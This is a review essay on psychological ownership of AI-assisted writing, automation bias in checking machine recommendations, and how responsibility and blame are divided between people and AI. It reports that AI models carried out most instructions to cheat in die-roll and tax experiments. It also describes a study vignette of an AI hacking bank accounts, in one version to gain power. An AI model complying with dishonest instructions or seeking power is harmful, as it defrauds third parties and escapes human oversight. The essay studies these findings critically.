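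In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) had people write short stories themselves or give an AI prompts of different lengths. People felt more ownership of the story after writing a longer prompt. Their comments suggest that they had thought more about the story and added plot details. A story written from a detailed prompt also contains more of the user's own material, so in this case the feeling of ownership rose with the person's contribution.

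Joshi and Vogel also got people to write longer prompts by making them hold down the submit button for longer when their prompt was short. A caseworker with such a button might explain to the software why one high month should or shouldn't count, or she might just add words until the delay disappeared.

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, tested AI help that came only on request. They asked 176 people to write a business email without AI, a project proposal with an "Ask AI" button, and a cover letter with help from "Emma", an AI presented as a writing coach. Each click produced at most one suggested sentence. Participants rated their ownership on a 7-point scale that combined questions about ownership, responsibility, and personal and emotional connection to the text.

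Compared with the email, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Participants also reported about 0.9 points less mental workload for both. About 30 percent of the final text came from the AI. Raters judged the proposals slightly worse than the emails, by 0.28 points out of 7, and found no clear difference between the cover letters and the emails. Each kind of help came with a different kind of document, so some of the fall in ownership could be due to the documents. People may feel less attached to a project proposal than to an email, with or without AI.

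The researchers recommend that writing tools wait until the user asks for help. That would avoid the interruptions that Bhat and colleagues' participants complained about, but this experiment doesn't show that it protects ownership. Every suggestion came on request, so there was no comparison with automatic ones, and ownership still seems to have fallen by about a point. To test the recommendation, researchers could give two groups the same suggestions, with one group receiving them automatically and the other on request.

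Zhang, Bu and Dhillon tested style matching. Half of the participants supplied a sample of their writing, and the software adapted its suggestions to it. These participants rated their ownership 0.43 points higher than the others did, although they took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI. Longer prompts, by contrast, had raised both ownership and contribution. A high ownership rating is therefore weak evidence that someone contributed much.

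Draxler and colleagues found no benefit from personalization, but they had only 15 people in each group, and the personalized postcards were only slightly closer to participants' own writing than the standard ones. They also told everyone that the AI was personalized. In Zhang, Bu and Dhillon's experiment, only the personalized group supplied a sample, so supplying it, or knowing that the software would use it, could have produced some of the increase.

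*Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem in a study of apps rather than texts. Three hundred people each chose a goal, such as walking more, and in four of the five groups an AI then built an app to help with it. Everyone answered three questions about their interests and motivation, but the software passed the answers to the AI in only two of the groups. Among people who couldn't revise their app, those with a personalized one felt more ownership (d = 0.42, p = 0.022). This finding is fragile, because the researchers treated it as exploratory and did not correct for their many comparisons, and because the group with both personalization and revisions showed no clear increase.

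The chance to revise the app had no detectable effect on ownership. People who made more revisions reported less ownership, but they may have revised more because they disliked what they got. The revision process was also crude, because each request made the AI rebuild the whole app from the original plan, without the current version or any earlier requests. Someone who asked for a second change could therefore lose the first. Editing a letter sentence by sentence gives a person far more control over the result.

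People can also steer the machine before it produces anything. For *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) built a tool for making images, stories and videos that first asks clarifying questions and displays the assumptions it has drawn from the user's prompt, which the user can correct. Eight of the researchers' colleagues at Google tried it for half an hour, then rated its effect from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change. The averages were 4.09 for sense of agency and 3.89 for control, but only 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship.

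With eight participants and no comparison group, these averages are weak evidence, but the comments help explain why people might feel less ownership than control. One participant, who had picked from a list of options at every step, felt no ownership of the result and was no longer sure it was what they had originally wanted. Another thought they would have felt more ownership if they had started with their own idea. Like the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study, both had many choices to make but hadn't supplied the idea.

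Designers have also proposed features that nobody has properly tested for their effect on ownership. Bhat and colleagues propose showing suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is clear, and putting those that might change her topic or stance in a sidebar. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon's editor showed suggestions in grey until the writer accepted them, when they turned black and looked the same as her own words. The three researchers propose permanently marking text that came from the AI. Such marks would also help a manager see how much of the driver's letter the caseworker had written.

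### Brain activity while writing with ChatGPT

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded people's sense of ownership of essays they wrote, and their brain activity while writing, using EEG, which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a tool for reflecting on one's use of AI, reports that among the 54 participants, those who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain networks, the lowest sense of ownership, and difficulty recalling what they had written. The preprint introduced the term "cognitive debt" for this reduced engagement, which seemed to persist when ChatGPT users later wrote without ChatGPT. But only 18 people took part in that last session, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes.

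Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue with good reason for a more conservative interpretation. Composing a paragraph and evaluating one from ChatGPT are different tasks, so we should expect different brain activity, and it needn't mean that anything is wrong. People also find it harder to recall sentences they didn't compose. The word "debt" implies later harm, but the evidence for that comes from a session with too few people to measure it reliably. The finding about ownership is better supported because other experiments also found lower ownership with AI.

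### Whether editing restores authorship

Suppose the software drafts the whole letter to the driver and the caseworker edits it. Whether she becomes its author depends partly on what authorship requires. Draxler and colleagues cite the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, under which an author must do all of the following:

- contribute significantly to the conception of the work or the analysis of its data
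- draft the work or critically revise it
- approve the final version
- take responsibility for it

Under these rules, an author can critically revise a draft instead of writing it, but must also have contributed to the conception or analysis. The rules are for research papers, and an office could reasonably ask less of someone who signs letters. Still, the rules show why editing alone might not be enough.

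Editing a text can arguably be enough to make it the writer's own. People get many of their ideas from others, and make them their own by questioning them and finding reasons to keep them. A writer who removes a weak argument from a draft and adds a better one has changed what it says, whoever wrote it first. Some of Bhat and colleagues' participants did part of this when they explained from their own experience why they agreed with a suggestion.

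But most of the edits they described changed the wording and kept the idea. Such edits may still make a text feel more personal, and the style-matching result suggests that a familiar voice can increase ownership even when the writer contributes nothing more. Editing therefore seems likely to restore authorship only when the writer reconsiders the points and reasons as well as the phrasing, although much lighter edits can restore the feeling of authorship.

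None of these experiments tested this directly. Researchers could ask writers to list their main points before seeing a draft, then let some edit only its wording and others edit anything. They could then check how many of each writer's points appear in the finished text, and separately ask the writers to rate how much the text felt like theirs. If the two groups felt equal ownership but only those who could edit anything restored their own points, the feeling would be a poor guide to authorship.

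The caseworker might soften the letter's opening and add a sympathetic sentence about the driver's rent. The letter could then sound like her and feel like hers, but it would still refuse him for the software's reason. If she questioned whether one high month should decide the claim, and rewrote the letter to ask for his payslips, she would have made a different decision herself.

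## Experiments on how well people check machine recommendations

A caseworker who reviews the driver's claim can feel in control and think of the letter as hers, yet fail to notice that the refusal is wrong. She can also overturn a refusal that was right. Experimenters study checking by giving people problems with known answers, mixing in some wrong recommendations, and counting how often people follow the wrong ones.

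### Losing track while monitoring

People who have been supervising an automated system are often bad at taking over when it fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, they have difficulty detecting the failure, understanding the system's state and working out what to do next.

Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012), in *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, list the usual explanations for why people supervise automated systems poorly. People become less vigilant when there is rarely anything to notice, and complacent about a machine that has nearly always been right. They also lose situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is going on, because they take in information passively and get different feedback than they would if they were operating the system. An experiment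 on a navigation task supports this last explanation. When the software advising participants failed, low awareness was associated with slow decisions, and participants who had kept more control lost less awareness.

Making people look at the task may not be enough. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes a study of partly automated driving in which reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and watch the road, but they still failed to stop the car from hitting an object. Similarly, a record that the caseworker had the driver's file open for two minutes is weak evidence that she would have noticed a mistake in it.

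Someone who only reviews a claim may also remember less about it. In 1978, the psychologists Slamecka and Graf described the generation effect, in which people remember what they produce better than what they read. Some participants read a pair of words such as "rapid" and "fast", while others saw "rapid" and the letter "f" and had to produce the second word. Those who produced the words later remembered more of them.

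The effect applies only partly to decisions. It gives some reason to expect that a caseworker who worked out the refusal herself could explain it better to a tribunal months later. But the effect concerns memory, and a well-remembered refusal can still be wrong. Remembering her own answer clearly might even make her slower to give it up when the software has a better one.

### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

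For *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students perform a simplified flying task. They kept a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. About half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

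| | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 6 events that it failed to announce | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 |
| All 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

The 6 in the table follows from the other totals, since students without the aid had no wrong instructions to obey. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3 percent. Students with the aid also obeyed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, although they could have seen from the gauges or map that the instructions were wrong. Only one student with the aid never obeyed a wrong instruction, and 23 percent obeyed all six.

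On average, these students thought that about 82 percent of the aid's instructions were right, when 94 percent were. A caseworker's low opinion of her software may therefore do little to stop her from following it when it is wrong. Students who said afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but those errors may have influenced their answers.

Despite these errors, students did better with the aid. They gained about 11 correct responses when it was right and lost about 6 when it was wrong. The aid was wrong on 12 events in 100. If students had reacted the same way to a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong on about 20 in 100.

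Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in pairs. Having a partner made no significant difference, though the partner also had arithmetic problems to do. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no significant difference either. Students obeyed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions after ordinary training and 3.31 after being told they must verify every instruction, which was not a reliable improvement. The average fell to 2.59 when the training explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Even this training did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

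A benefits office that put "Please check before approving" above the approval button would be using a remedy that failed here. Showing caseworkers real examples of the software's mistakes might work better, but caseworkers would still need another way to find problems the software doesn't flag.

### When a reviewer improves on the machine

Suppose the office can only grant or refuse a claim, and the software is right 90 percent of the time. The caseworker catches a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct answers. The accuracy of the two together is:

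joint accuracy = 0.9(1 − f) + 0.1d

In 1,000 claims, the software gets 900 right and 100 wrong. If *d* is 0.5, the caseworker corrects 50 errors. If *f* is 0.03, she also changes 27 correct answers to wrong ones, so 923 claims end up right, or 92.3 percent. If *f* is 0.10, she changes 90 correct answers to wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 86 percent, below the 90 percent the office would have got by sending out the software's answers unread.

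Review improves accuracy only if 0.1d is greater than 0.9f, so *d* must be more than nine times *f*. For software with accuracy *a*, the condition is:

d / f > a / (1 − a)

If the software is right 99 percent of the time, the ratio has to exceed 99, so a caseworker who catches half of the errors must overturn fewer than about 1 in 200 correct answers.

The condition also means that more than half of her changes must be right. When *f* is 0.10, she changes 140 answers in 1,000 and only 50 (36 percent) of them are right. The office could therefore find out whether review helps by re-examining a sample of the changed claims, without estimating *d* or *f*.

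Suppose that she would be right 80 percent of the time on her own, that her errors are unrelated to the software's, and that she changes its answer whenever she disagrees. Then *d* is 0.8, *f* is 0.2 and the joint accuracy is 80 percent, the same as without the software. To improve on the software, she has to tell mere disagreement from a good reason to override it, such as a payslip that the software never received.

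The formula counts all errors equally, but wrongly refusing someone help with rent may be worse than wrongly granting it. It also assumes that anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. If the right response to the driver's claim is to ask for payslips, the caseworker could reject the recommendation to refuse the claim, grant it instead and still be wrong.

### Seeing the answer before or after judging

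A caseworker who sees "refuse" before opening the file may also judge the evidence differently, because people's judgements tend to stay close to the answer they started from. This tendency is called anchoring. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a diagnosis first, then saw the AI's answers and could revise it. The researchers took the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer.

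Radiologists who saw the AI's output first agreed with it on 91 percent of findings, compared with 89 percent for those who made their own diagnosis first. For findings that the AI marked as present, agreement was 71 percent and 65 percent, respectively. These differences are small, and because there were so few radiologists, the researchers used a looser significance threshold than usual (p < 0.1).

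The findings about which the AI was only moderately confident provide better evidence of anchoring. A red triangle appeared next to a finding if the AI's confidence was 60 percent or more. Radiologists who saw the AI's output first reported 48 percent of the findings just above this threshold and 20 percent of those just below it, a gap of 28 points. Among those who diagnosed first, the gap was 15 points (40 and 25 percent). They rarely revised their diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, so their gap must mostly reflect differences between the findings. The extra 13 points in the other group are a reasonable estimate of the triangle's influence.

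The task had only two options for each finding, so the results give *d* and *f* directly. The two rows for them below cover only the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, where the correct answers are most trustworthy.

| | AI first | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Share of the AI's errors avoided (*d*) | 62% | 66% |
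| Share of the AI's correct answers rejected (*f*) | 4% | 6% |
| Average time per image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |
| Agreement that the AI increased speed (1–7) | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Willingness to use such a tool (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.2 |

Diagnosing first seems to have made radiologists more likely to resist the AI, whether it was wrong or right. The AI was right on 94 percent of all findings. If it did as well on the findings used for *d* and *f*, review would improve accuracy only if the ratio of *d* to *f* exceeded about 16. The ratio was roughly 16 for radiologists who saw the AI's output first and 11 for those who diagnosed first. By this measure, review by radiologists who saw the output first left the AI's accuracy about the same, and review by those who diagnosed first lowered it slightly. However, the differences between the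 groups are too small to be sure of.

Accuracy is also a misleading measure here. Only about 7 percent of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93 percent, higher than the radiologists in the experiment. The radiologists in both groups missed slightly fewer real findings than the AI (16 or 17 percent, compared with 18) and raised more false alarms. Someone who worries more about missing a disease than about an unnecessary follow-up might prefer the radiologists' diagnoses to the AI's.

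The radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, and kept about 95 percent of the diagnoses that conflicted with it. They may have been anchored too, but on their own answers. A caseworker who has typed "grant" and then sees "refuse" may find it easier to dismiss the software than to reopen a question she had settled. Fogliato and colleagues also found that radiologists who saw the AI's answers first were more likely to want a colleague's opinion after reporting a finding that the AI had not marked (11 percent of such findings, compared with 6 percent). This suggests that they took disagreement with the AI more seriously.

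The order made almost no difference for findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists reported 67 percent of the urgent findings that the AI marked when they saw its answers first, and 65 percent when they diagnosed first. Perhaps they looked harder when more was at stake. But the researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the results, and the radiologists knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers.

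### Making people think before they follow

Asking for an answer first is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts quick judgement and makes people think as they decide. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such functions in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

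Some participants worked without the AI, and others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The rest had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
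| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing functions reduced the share of participants who followed it from 64 to 48 percent and more than tripled the share who answered correctly. About a quarter of the participants with forcing functions rejected the wrong ingredient the AI suggested but then picked another wrong one. Overall, participants with forcing functions still did much worse on the same questions than people who never saw the AI's suggestion.

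Forcing functions made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The percentages in the table imply that, when the AI was right, about 72 percent of people picked the right ingredient if they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67 percent did if they had a forcing function. Forcing functions therefore seem to have made people a little more likely to reject good suggestions too. Because correct suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, this cancelled out most of the benefit of rejecting the wrong ones. With or without a forcing function, people did worse than the AI would have done alone.

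Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing functions, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Participants rated systems with forcing functions as significantly more complex but did not trust or like them significantly less, so the paper's claim that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most is only partly right. The researchers also found that people who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

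The benefit may also depend on the person. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy demanding thought improved at choosing both which ingredient to replace and what to replace it with, while the others clearly improved only at choosing which ingredient to replace. A forcing function might similarly help a caseworker who doesn't enjoy such thinking notice a mistake but not work out what to do instead.

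Neither the radiologists nor these participants used a language model. A current model can give the caseworker a paragraph of reasons for refusing the driver, and the moral-dilemma experiment suggested that an AI's reasons make it more persuasive. If she decided first, she might revise her answer more readily than the radiologists did. This would help when the model was right, but it could undo the protection that deciding first is supposed to give her.

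### When checking beats deciding alone

A reviewer whose decisions with the machine are less accurate than the machine's alone may still do better than she would without it. In the earlier example, the caseworker and the software together were right on 86 percent of claims, while the software alone would have been right on 90 percent. If the caseworker alone would be right on 80 percent, claimants are still better off when she uses the software. Skitka's students and Buçinca and colleagues' participants were in this position, since they made many mistakes because of the machine but more overall without it.

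Checking can also be much easier than deciding. If the software calculates that the driver's earnings average just under the limit, the caseworker can check this in a minute by adding up three payslips. Without the software, she would first have to find the payslips, look up the rule and work out which months count. Buçinca and colleagues' participants found the task significantly less difficult with the AI, even with a forcing function. An office could use the effort it saves on simple claims to give difficult ones more attention.

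This argument is weaker when the answer is hard to verify. The caseworker has to judge whether one high month should count against the driver, and she may have to do most of the work of deciding before she can tell whether the software is right. Wrong answers can also create work. One of the radiologists complained of spending time "searching for something" that turned out not to be there. People who wrote with an assistant saved little time overall, because they had to evaluate its suggestions.

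If the software is more accurate than the caseworker and she makes its results worse, then on accuracy alone the office should stop asking her. But the software can be right 90 percent of the time overall and still usually be wrong on a particular group of claims, and she might be much better at those. The office could let most of the simple claims through and have her decide first on the rest. It could also have her decide a random sample without seeing the software's answers, which would help it notice if the software got worse.

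### Whether accountability makes people check

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether people check a machine more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Students did a simulated flying task, and those who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Being accountable for other parts of the task did not have this benefit. This matters in an office that counts how many claims each caseworker closes in a day, because caseworkers are then accountable for speed, and approving the software's answer is the quickest way to close a claim.

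Holding people accountable has not consistently improved their performance with automated aids. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights, making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. They made more errors with an aid that was right 60 percent of the time than with one that was right 80 percent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

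Lerner (2003) reviewed research on accountability in general and likewise concluded that it can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse, depending on the circumstances. Many researchers who study judgement recommend holding people accountable for how they decide rather than for the outcome, because fear of a bad outcome can make people think less carefully and stick to failing plans. For the caseworker, this would mean having to show which documents she compared with the software's answer, whether or not the driver appealed.

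A general reminder of responsibility may do little to make people check more thoroughly. In an experiment on hiring decisions made with software, people checked its output more thoroughly after learning about its errors, but not after learning that they were responsible for the result. This fits Skitka's finding that explaining the errors worked better than telling people to verify.

Accountability could change *f* as well as *d*. If the office blames the caseworker only for wrong refusals that she approved, she may start granting claims that the software was right to refuse. If it asks her to justify every change but no approvals, the safest course for her is to approve everything. If she did, both *d* and *f* would be zero, and joint accuracy would be 90 percent, the same as the software achieves without her. To find out which rule works best, researchers would need to hold some reviewers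 accountable only for wrong approvals, others only for wrong changes and others for both, and then count both kinds of mistake.

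## Experiments on who feels responsible and who is blamed

A caseworker who feels answerable for a decision has a reason to check it. Working with software could weaken that feeling, and it could also change whom the tribunal blames for a wrong refusal. Researchers have studied the first effect by letting people hand decisions to a machine, and the second by describing to observers cases where a person and an AI both contributed to some harm.

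### Cheating through a machine

If people feel less responsible for what a machine does on their behalf, they should be more willing to have it do something wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, which reports 13 experiments with, according to Disabled World, more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

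In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Those with the program instructed it in one of three ways:

- Rules: they stated what the program should report for each number on the die.
- Examples: they trained it on one of three sets of past reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six.
- Goal: they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

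A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to use the program, and about half did with each kind of instruction. Honesty rates among those who used it were about the same as in the first experiment.

| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| The program, following rules | about 75% |
| The program, trained on examples | about 50% |
| The program, given a goal | about 15% |

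Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would be less honest with examples and goals, because both let them make the program cheat without telling it how. They had not expected honesty to drop with rules too, since cheating with rules means spelling out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a one as a six.

The 15 percent figure is partly a result of the scoring. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so people who set the dial at random would have scored about 14 percent. The main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead, so the effect is real. But the percentages for different kinds of instruction aren't strictly comparable.

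In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for a human agent and for an AI. By the participants' own account, about 25 percent of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between the two agents. In a tax game where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, people wanted the AI to declare 82.9 percent of their earnings and the human 85.0 percent. Using a machine rather than a person therefore made little difference to what people asked for, while using the dial made a large difference. People writing freely could have been just as vague, so a dial with "maximize profit" at one end may also have suggested cheating to people who wouldn't have thought of asking for it.

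The agents themselves differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they earned more by complying. The AI models carried out about 60 percent in the tax game and 95 percent in the die-roll task. These models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may comply at higher or lower rates. But a manager who wants staff to deny valid claims has to find people willing to do it, which is unnecessary with a compliant machine.

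In *Tempted to cheat*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan describes the AI as a psychological buffer. She compares using it to sending a drone into a shop to take something instead of stealing it in person. The experiments show the behaviour she describes but not the feeling. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, but found no clear way to interpret the answers.

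### Why people let a machine decide

People might cheat more through a machine because they feel less like the cause of what it does. They might value deniability, the ability to tell others or themselves that they never meant the machine to cheat. Or they might hand over the decision to avoid the guilt or other moral discomfort they would expect to feel if they acted themselves.

Research on the sense of agency suggests that people feel less responsible because they feel less like the cause of what happens. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of hiring software, describes how people feel less responsible for a task they share with others, including automated systems. *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* links following harmful orders with both less felt responsibility and a weaker sense of agency. But the two feelings can weaken together without one causing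 the other, and they don't always weaken together. When software advised the military cadets, they felt less responsible, but their intentional binding, an indirect measure of the sense of agency, did not significantly change.

Spaccasassi, Cenka and colleagues, in *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments*, measured binding and agency ratings in 70 people, who then judged short clips of one person hurting another. Those with a stronger sense of agency judged accidental harm more severely. The researchers suggest that people who feel more responsible for their own actions also hold others more responsible. This is a correlation from a pilot study of how people judge others, so it doesn't show that a caseworker who feels little agency over a click will feel little responsibility for the refusal.

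Deniability explains why people cheated more with a goal than with rules, but it can't easily explain why honesty fell when people had to write explicit rules. In the interview, Köbis describes follow-up work led by Neele Engelmann, in which people misused a setting less when it was labeled "maximize cheating" than when it was labeled "maximize profit". A label shouldn't affect whether people feel they caused the result, so its effect is evidence against the explanation about causes. It doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, because the word "cheating" makes the intention harder to deny and also reminds people that cheating is wrong. Explaining how the system worked did not reduce misuse.

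Most of the evidence that people delegate to avoid guilt comes from experiments on giving. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025), participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by sending the recipient a payment code, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35 percent did, and they gave significantly less than the others. People who usually care more about others' interests were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which makes sense if they had more guilt to avoid.

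Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that the AI made it morally easier to keep the money. But participants chose whether to use it, and those who already planned to give little may have been more likely to do so. Participants who held the AI more responsible also used it more, but they may have formed that belief as an excuse. Assigning the AI to people at random would show whether it made them less generous. The effect of delegation also seems to depend on the situation, since *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite result in a game about a shared risk.

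Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, removed the selfish motive by giving participants a choice from which they gained nothing. They chose between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin supplements for seven. Some could delegate the choice to an AI and others to another participant. In the first study, of 800 people, mostly students, 17 percent delegated to the AI and 6.75 percent to the other participant. In the second, of about 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 percent. People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, particularly if they delegated to the AI, although they may have been less inclined to feel responsible in the first place.

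The reasons students gave offer little support for Hüholt and Szech's argument that the chance to shift responsibility helps to explain why people preferred the AI. The published percentages imply that 13 of the 68 students who delegated to the AI said they wanted to hand over responsibility, as did 12 of the 27 who delegated to a person. That is about 3 percent of all the students in each group. The main difference between the groups was that 30 students said the AI would make a better decision, while one said this of the person.

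That belief could be an excuse. In the second study, people who could delegate to an AI rated its abilities higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (2.81 compared with 2.63 out of 5), while people who could delegate only to a person rated AI the same in both cases. The researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, so the difference is probably genuine, but it is small. Most of the students may simply have thought a computer would be good at comparing charities.

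The benefits office, not the caseworker, decided that software would propose an answer, but she still chooses how much of the file to read before approving that answer. If she avoids reading the file because a hard case is unpleasant to think about, she is in much the same position as Hüholt and Szech's delegators.

### How observers divide blame between a user and an AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had people in the UK and the US read about an AI that takes money by hacking into bank accounts. About 160 people each read one of three versions:

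- Low AI agency: the user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts.
- Medium AI agency: the user tells it to make money, and the AI decides to hack.
- High AI agency: the AI decides by itself to seek power, and hacks to get money for this.

They then rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| | Low AI agency | Medium AI agency | High AI agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| User as a cause | 82 | 51 | 48 |
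| AI as a cause | 62 | 80 | 78 |
| Blame for the user | 87 | 50 | 49 |
| Blame for the AI | 47 | 74 | 73 |

Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence that observers respond to autonomy. But the user's request also changes, from a crime in the low version to something harmless in the medium version, so observers may have been blaming whoever first chose to do wrong. That would also explain why the extra autonomy in the high version made almost no difference. A version in which the user dictates lawful steps that turn out to cause harm would help separate the two explanations.

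In the high version, the user chose neither the goal nor the means but still received a blame rating of 49. Some researchers use the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for a system she barely controlled.

Another 160 people read versions with the roles reversed, in which the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Observers blamed a human more than an AI for the same act. A human who ordered the hacking got a blame rating of 87, and an AI got 57. When the instruction was only to make money, a human who decided to hack got 94, and an AI got 74.

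Blame for the user also depended on what else was in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, ratings of the user fell, even though the user had now left the AI unsupervised. When they described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that acts on its plans, blame for the user in the medium version fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. These comparisons are between groups recruited for different studies, so differences between the participants could explain some of the change. If the effect is real, the tribunal might blame the caseworker less after hearing a detailed account of how the software works, even if nothing in that account concerns her.

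### Blame for reviewing, following and overriding

The user in these stories gives orders, while the caseworker receives recommendations. Liu and Li (2026) studied a role closer to the caseworker's in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*. They asked 300 adults to read about a legal decision that gave too little weight to mitigating evidence, then rate how responsible the human reviewer and the AI were on 7-point scales.

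| What the AI and the reviewer did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The AI searched documents and the reviewer decided | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| The AI recommended and the reviewer could revise or reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| The AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The caseworker's job is closest to the second row, where observers still held the reviewer more responsible than the AI. Each step from row to row gave the AI more work and the reviewer less authority and fewer chances to intervene. Observers may therefore have held reviewers less responsible because the reviewers had less control, so the fall in responsibility needn't mean that reviewers escape blame they deserve. Liu and Li say their design can't separate the effects of these changes.

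In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), observers judged both people who had followed selfish or generous advice and people who had defied it. Liu and Li did not compare reviewers who followed the AI's advice with those who rejected it. Observers rated responsibility on a scale where 50 meant the person and the adviser were equally responsible and higher numbers meant the adviser was more responsible. When someone followed selfish advice, the average was 38 for a human adviser and 36 for an AI, so observers assigned most of the responsibility to the person who acted. The two-point difference between advisers is too small to matter much, and observers did not punish people less for following a human than for following an AI.

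Hüholt and Szech cite a different result by Feier and colleagues, in which people who had delegated a task that ended badly were punished less if they had delegated it to a machine. The two findings may be compatible, because people who take advice still make the final choice, unlike people who delegate. It isn't obvious whether an observer would see the caseworker's click as delegating or as taking advice.

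The caseworker would also want to know whether people blame her more for approving a wrong refusal or for overturning a correct one. The advice experiment didn't test this, because its advice was selfish or generous rather than correct or incorrect. Researchers could describe the same harm to a claimant in two versions, one where the caseworker followed incorrect advice and one where she rejected correct advice, and compare how much observers blame her.

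### Blame in teams with an AI

Other results seem to show that an AI increases the blame people receive rather than reducing it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people. Participants were told about a person at a bank who worked in a two-member team with either an AI or a colleague. The team had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two members, with 100 meaning that the first person was fully responsible.

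That person's share was higher with an AI in every study. When participants judged someone else, it averaged about 65 with an AI and 51 to 54 with a colleague in one study, and 64 with an AI and 55 with a colleague in another. When they imagined being on the team, the share was 7 to 10 points higher with an AI. Participants also saw the human as more autonomous than the AI, which statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that measured it.

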